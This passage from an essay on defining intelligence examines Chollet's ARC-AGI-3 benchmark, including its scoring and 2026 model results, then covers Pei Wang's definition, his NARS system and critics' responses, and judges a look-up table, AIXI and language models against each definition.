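ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has a handful of possible actions. It must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, over several levels that build on one another. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

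The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

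At launch, the best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Some critics thought the test was unfair. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported complaints about the squared penalty. It also reported Chollet's argument that when people got better results by building elaborate software around the models, the human intelligence was in that software. The foundation's own tests support him. With software that researchers at Duke had developed on a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

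Six months after launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup. ARC Prize also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without stating the setup.

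Chollet's objection to custom software applies less to the adapted setup, because it improves a model's memory without giving it instructions on how to play. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* notes that commercial developers normally tailor such software to each model. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted results are probably better evidence of what these models can learn when they don't lose track of their own reasoning.

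On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need to explore far more than people, even in games it could solve.

Chollet had also expected slower progress. In remarks quoted in a Hacker News thread started by the user intenex, he said he had predicted that it would take about a year for a frontier model to master ARC-AGI-3, about twice as long as it took. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, on the grounds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Astra has met that standard in these games, but how far this extends beyond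 them is an open question.

### How much of the formula the scores capture

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the 2019 definition than earlier versions were because it measures how much interaction a system needs to learn. The number of actions is only a rough measure of experience, since one action may reveal a whole rule while another reveals nothing.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between actions is not penalized. Chollet's formula also ignores computation, though he suggested that others could add it. Adding it would make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

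The benchmark doesn't measure generalization difficulty. Its designers checked that the games differ from one another by testing whether a single program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. But this check doesn't measure how much the games differ from a model's training data. The formula for generalization difficulty may not suit the original puzzles either. Under it, a puzzle has zero generalization difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations is the intended one, as often seems likely, however hard that rule is to find.

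The biggest gap is that the ARC score does not account for priors. Suppose System A from the illustration had needed only as much experience as System B, 0.15. Its score would be 2.4, while B's would still be 0.11. In a game, both might finish in the same number of moves and get the same ARC score. In 2019, Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, which would seem to exclude every large language model. The foundation instead relies on keeping the games new and secret.

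That rules out memorizing the games, but not practising on thousands of similar ones. In February 2026, according to the same Hacker News thread, Chollet predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted the benchmark. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from better learning and how much from more relevant priors. Human players also bring more than innate knowledge, since many have played video games for years. The results are good evidence that the best models can now learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from very little interaction, but much weaker evidence about the ratio in Chollet's formula.

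### Verdicts on the three systems

Block's look-up table is a skill program and produces no other skill programs. If one treats it as an intelligent system anyway, it contains the whole solution from the start. Its priors are then close to 1 and its generalization difficulty is close to 0, so its score is also close to 0. A larger table would not score higher, as it would under Legg and Hutter's measure.

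AIXI has no score because Chollet's framework covers only systems that can run on a computer, but a computable approximation could have one. It would start with few priors and use its experience thoroughly, both of which the formula favours, and its enormous need for computation wouldn't lower its score. Chollet argues that a system that only picks the simplest program consistent with its data can't handle tasks with any generalization difficulty. But AIXI also considers longer programs consistent with its data, so it could still recover when the simplest one fails. On human tasks, AIXI would probably need more experience than a system that starts with core knowledge.

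The large language model's score depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the training procedure, the finished model is only a skill program, and the procedure probably scores poorly because it needs so much data to produce that program. If the system is the finished model, which works out a new game in its scratchpad, everything it learned in training counts as priors to the extent that it is relevant to the game. Losing the scratchpad's contents afterwards doesn't lower the model's score, because Chollet's systems start each task afresh. The model needs little experience to learn an ARC-AGI-3 game, so its score could be high, but only if its training had not already supplied most of the solution.

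## Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang's definition of intelligence centers on coping with too little time and knowledge. Neither Legg and Hutter's measure nor Chollet's penalizes a system for thinking slowly or using enormous computing power.

### Four requirements and five kinds of AI

Wang takes four requirements for a definition of intelligence from Carnap. The definition must be similar to ordinary usage, so it has to include normal human beings and exclude a program that only sorts lists, but it can ignore advertisers who say "intelligent" when they mean "better". It must be exact, so it cannot rest on other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking". It must be fruitful, so that engineers can use it to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Wang also wants it to be simple, because simple concepts are easier to use,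 not because they are more likely to be true.

Wang then sorts rival definitions by what a machine must share with a human to count as intelligent. To do this, he describes any agent by three sequences: its perceptions, its internal states, and its actions.

| Kind of definition | What has to resemble the human case | Example | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Perceptions, internal states and actions | Simulating the brain | Leaves little room for non-human intelligence |
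| Behaviour | Perceptions and actions | The Turing test | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Doing jobs that people do | Nothing determines which problems require intelligence |
| Function | How single abilities, such as planning, turn inputs into outputs | The chapters of a typical AI textbook | Separately developed abilities are hard to combine |
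| Principle | How a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | AIXI, and Wang's own system | Many researchers doubt that one principle can explain so much |

Wang compares these approaches to views of a mountain that, in a poem by Su Shi, looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. He prefers this to the common comparison with blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, because views, unlike parts, can't be assembled into the whole. He thinks the five kinds of definition lead to different machines. For example, even an accurate simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a body and a life history.

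### The definition, part by part

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He contrasts this with computation in the textbook sense, where a programmer defines a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm for it, and runs the algorithm on each case. That approach fails if nobody can define the problem precisely, if the system has no algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system has. People face all of these situations and still handle them reasonably well, and Wang takes this ability to be what intelligence is about.

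Wang uses "insufficient knowledge and resources" to mean three conditions. The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it has to manage. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive while it is busy, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. It must also be open, which means it may require a particular format or language but can't restrict the content of what people tell it or ask of it, even if this contradicts its beliefs or exceeds its skills.

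"Insufficient" is stronger than "limited". A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang makes this point about bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's theory of how people make decisions with limited information and time. A system could satisfy that theory by accepting only tasks it is sure to complete, but Wang's definition requires it to accept other tasks too.

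For Wang, adaptation happens within a single system's lifetime and depends on its own experience, which excludes evolution. The word refers to the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. In Legg and Hutter's story of the questioner who hands out $10 notes, the player who has learned to say yes is still adapting in this sense when the questioner shoots.

For Wang, intelligence does better than a fixed ability only where things change, but not too fast or too radically. He calls a fixed ability "instinct" in animals and "computation" in computers, and accepts that it is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In complete chaos, neither instinct nor intelligence works.

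### How NARS weighs evidence and divides its time

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a program built on this definition. Its designers supply the inference rules and control routines, while most of its knowledge comes from experience. None of its beliefs is an axiom, because new evidence can change any of them.

Each belief carries two numbers, a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$:

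$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here $w$ is the amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the part that supports the belief, and $k$ is a positive constant. Suppose $k$ is 1 and nine of ten trains observed on a route were on time. The belief that trains on this route are on time then has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. The next train will change the frequency to 10/11 if it is on time or 9/11 if it is not. The gap between these two values is 1/11, which is 1 minus the confidence. So the higher the confidence, the less the next case can change the frequency.

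If only five of the next ten trains are on time, the combined evidence is 14 out of 20. The frequency falls to 0.7, but the confidence rises to about 0.95.

Nine on-time trains out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 give the same frequency, 0.9, but one more late train would lower the first figure to 0.82 and the second only to 0.899. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang summarizes one of his articles by saying that it takes "two numbers" to measure the evidence for a belief properly. A statistician could store the same information as a range of possible frequencies with a probability for each, so this doesn't by itself show that NARS needs something other than probability theory. Wang also argues that a system short of time can't guarantee that its beliefs are consistent with one another, as probability theory requires.

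NARS combines beliefs in several ways. From "robins are birds" and "birds fly", it can deduce that robins fly. From "robins are birds" and "robins fly", it can guess by induction that birds fly. From "robins fly" and "birds fly", it can guess by abduction that robins are birds. The same reasoning would lead it to guess that bats are birds, so such guesses start with low confidence. Each is based on at most one piece of evidence, which limits its confidence to 0.5 when $k$ is 1.

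NARS never has enough time to follow every line of reasoning to its end. New tasks keep arriving from outside and from its own reasoning, and it divides its time among them by priority, which it estimates from experience. As a simplified example, suppose three tasks have priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each gets time in proportion to its priority. Out of 100 inference steps, they get 60, 30 and 10. If an urgent task with a priority of 1.0 then arrives, it gets 50 of the next 100 steps, and the others get 30, 15 and 5.

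The beliefs that NARS applies to a task also depend on its experience up to that moment. If someone asks the same question twice, the system may reason differently and reach a different answer. According to Wang, attention and forgetting result from this way of allocating resources, so nobody has to program them separately.

Wang's definition has a mixed record by his own standard of fruitfulness. It has guided the design of NARS for three decades, and his list of papers includes projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Cisco that combined NARS with other techniques. But NARS has shown a far narrower range of abilities than large language models, whose developers did not start from his definition. Wang doesn't present NARS as a competitor to specialized methods, and he advises against using it wherever a designer already has an efficient solution.

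### Whether resource limits belong in a definition

Legg and Hutter argue that including resource limits in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computer didn't have these limits, they argue, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

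The rat is a good argument against definitions that divide ability by size, as Choi's does, but not against Wang's, which gives no bonus for a small brain. The rat and the human both have to cope with too little time and knowledge, and if they do so equally well, they are equally intelligent by his definition too.

Wang concedes that finiteness seems a trivial requirement for any real machine, but he includes it mainly because most theoretical models ignore resource limits. Psychologists can leave these limits out because all people share them and psychologists want to know how people differ. He thinks the limits matter in a definition for machines, which has to separate minds from ordinary programs. He also notes that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or implicit.

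The "superfluous" half of Legg and Hutter's argument seems weak even for their own measure, which does not take into account how long a machine needs for each move. The "wrong" half is harder to settle. Legg and Hutter would call a machine with unlimited computing power intelligent because of what it achieves, while by Wang's definition it does not need intelligence. Ordinary usage is little help, because nobody has had to describe such a machine.

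Another of Wang's objections to AIXI seems mistaken as he states it. He writes that AIXI's actions can change only its rewards, not its environment, because a fixed probability distribution describes the environment. But that distribution covers how the environment responds to every sequence of actions, so an agent could burn down a bridge and then find it gone. The agent can't change the program that determines those responses.

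### Objections from the 2020 special issue

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted an issue to Wang's article. Dagmar Monett, Colin Lewis and colleagues (2020) discuss it from many points of view in *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*. Monett and Lewis, two of the editors, had published a survey in 2018 that, according to Wang, identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence.

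The computer scientist Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, finds Wang's definition too narrow for the field. He favours a "big tent" in which researchers with different definitions, or none, work side by side. He worries that people will use a narrow definition to dictate what counts as AI. He also denies that AI is a single thing to build or regulate, and wants policies for specific technologies in each sector.

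Wang had already conceded that no working definition is the correct one. He had also written that a journal reviewer deciding whether a paper belongs to the field can treat AI as whatever AI researchers do. So the two disagree less about intelligence than about whether AI researchers need to state a precise goal.

Stone's complaint about exactness is more serious. He notes that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to know what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. Even with the explanation, the definition provides no score. Wang says one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganizing it in more complicated ways, or adapting more efficiently, but he doesn't say how to weigh these against one another. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a property can allow comparisons without having a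 natural unit, and that some pairs of systems may have no ranking. A system that adapts quickly to a few kinds of data and one that adapts slowly to many could be such a pair.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that task success should count for somewhat more than it does in Wang's definition. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that the definition might miss. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces a shortage. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with uncertainty, such as a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could feed or shelter ourselves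 without modern technology and the knowledge of others.

The composer is probably not a counterexample, because no known procedure produces great symphonies and composing one therefore already means working with insufficient knowledge. The expert is a harder case. Wang had written that the shortage of knowledge and resources concerns a system's overall situation, not every task, but Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. If this expert could still learn when its knowledge ran out, it would keep the capacity that Wang's definition requires. If it could not, Wang would have to call its ability instinct, however impressive, which seems strange for an expert that learned everything it knows.

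Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines only intelligence and neglects the word "artificial". Wang considers that word secondary, but Rapaport thinks it raises a problem. If intelligence differs from computation, it is unclear what makes an intelligent computer program artificial. Rapaport instead proposes "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He lists belief, emotion, language, memory and perception, among other things, as parts of cognition, and leaves it to researchers to make each one precise.

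Wang answers the puzzle about computation by saying that each step NARS takes follows an algorithm, but the whole sequence of steps does not. The sequence depends on the system's state at the time and may never occur again, so it isn't a general method for that type of problem. Rapaport replies that nobody claimed a single algorithm had to do everything. AI programs have always used heuristics, which he defines as algorithms that solve a different problem well enough to serve for the original one. This weakens Wang's contrast between rigid programs and flexible minds. But Wang objected that Simon's early programs didn't learn or revise their heuristics, and nothing in Rapaport's definition requires them to.

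Rapaport also reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that, without the word "capacity", an action would stop being intelligent once a system understood it well enough not to need to adapt. This resembles the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once computers can do it. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, considers this connection a strength of the definition. In his view, people were right to stop calling such programs intelligent, because the programs could carry out a method but not create a new one.

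Thórisson, who has often written papers with Wang, calls Wang's definition the most important one so far, but he considers "adaptation" too loose, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the system or someone else can impose arbitrary conditions on how it adapts, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Wang's explanation already excludes sand and evolution without this addition, but the addition brings in the ability to pursue and change goals, which Wang's sentence leaves out.

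*John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) also centers on goals. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton argues that whether a system has goals depends partly on the observer. A householder may find it useful to think of a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm, while a repairer thinks about its parts. For Sutton, a system achieves goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. This conflicts with Wang's approach, in which intelligence depends on how a system works, regardless of who observes it.

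### Language models and the three verdicts

Wang distinguishes several meanings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction to the field that he updated in February 2026. It can mean solving every problem that humans can solve, an aim he associates with large language models. It can also mean solving every computable problem, as with AIXI, or being able to try every problem the system can represent, as with NARS. He writes that AGI is "not synonymous with LLMs" and lists ChatGPT as an example of the behavioural approach. In his view, claims that AGI already exists are only personal opinions, because researchers haven't agreed on a measure.

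Block's look-up table has no intelligence by Wang's definition, whatever its size. The requirement of insufficient knowledge and resources rules it out, because the table has a prepared answer for everything it accepts. A requirement to adapt wouldn't quite exclude it on its own. The table has an entry for every possible conversation, including those in which someone teaches it a new word, so from the outside it would seem to learn.

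AIXI starts with insufficient knowledge, since it must learn which environment it is in, but it has unlimited resources. It considers every possibility before each action, however long that takes, so it fails Wang's requirements of finiteness and real-time operation. An approximation that had to choose which possibilities to examine before a deadline would come closer to meeting them.

The large language model is the hardest to judge. Wang objected in 2019 that deep learning systems have trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece, and that their training aims at a single mapping from inputs to outputs. A model with fixed parameters is such a mapping, but its input includes everything in its scratchpad, so its behaviour changes with experience. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to explain as a fixed skill. Possible conversations vastly outnumber the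 model's parameters, so unlike the table, it can't store an answer for each one and has to work with incomplete knowledge.

The model does less well on real-time operation, since by itself it doesn't divide its time among competing tasks. What it learns in a conversation is also usually lost afterwards. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so under his definition the model seems to deserve some credit for adapting within a conversation. An agent that saves what it has learned and uses it in later tasks would deserve more.
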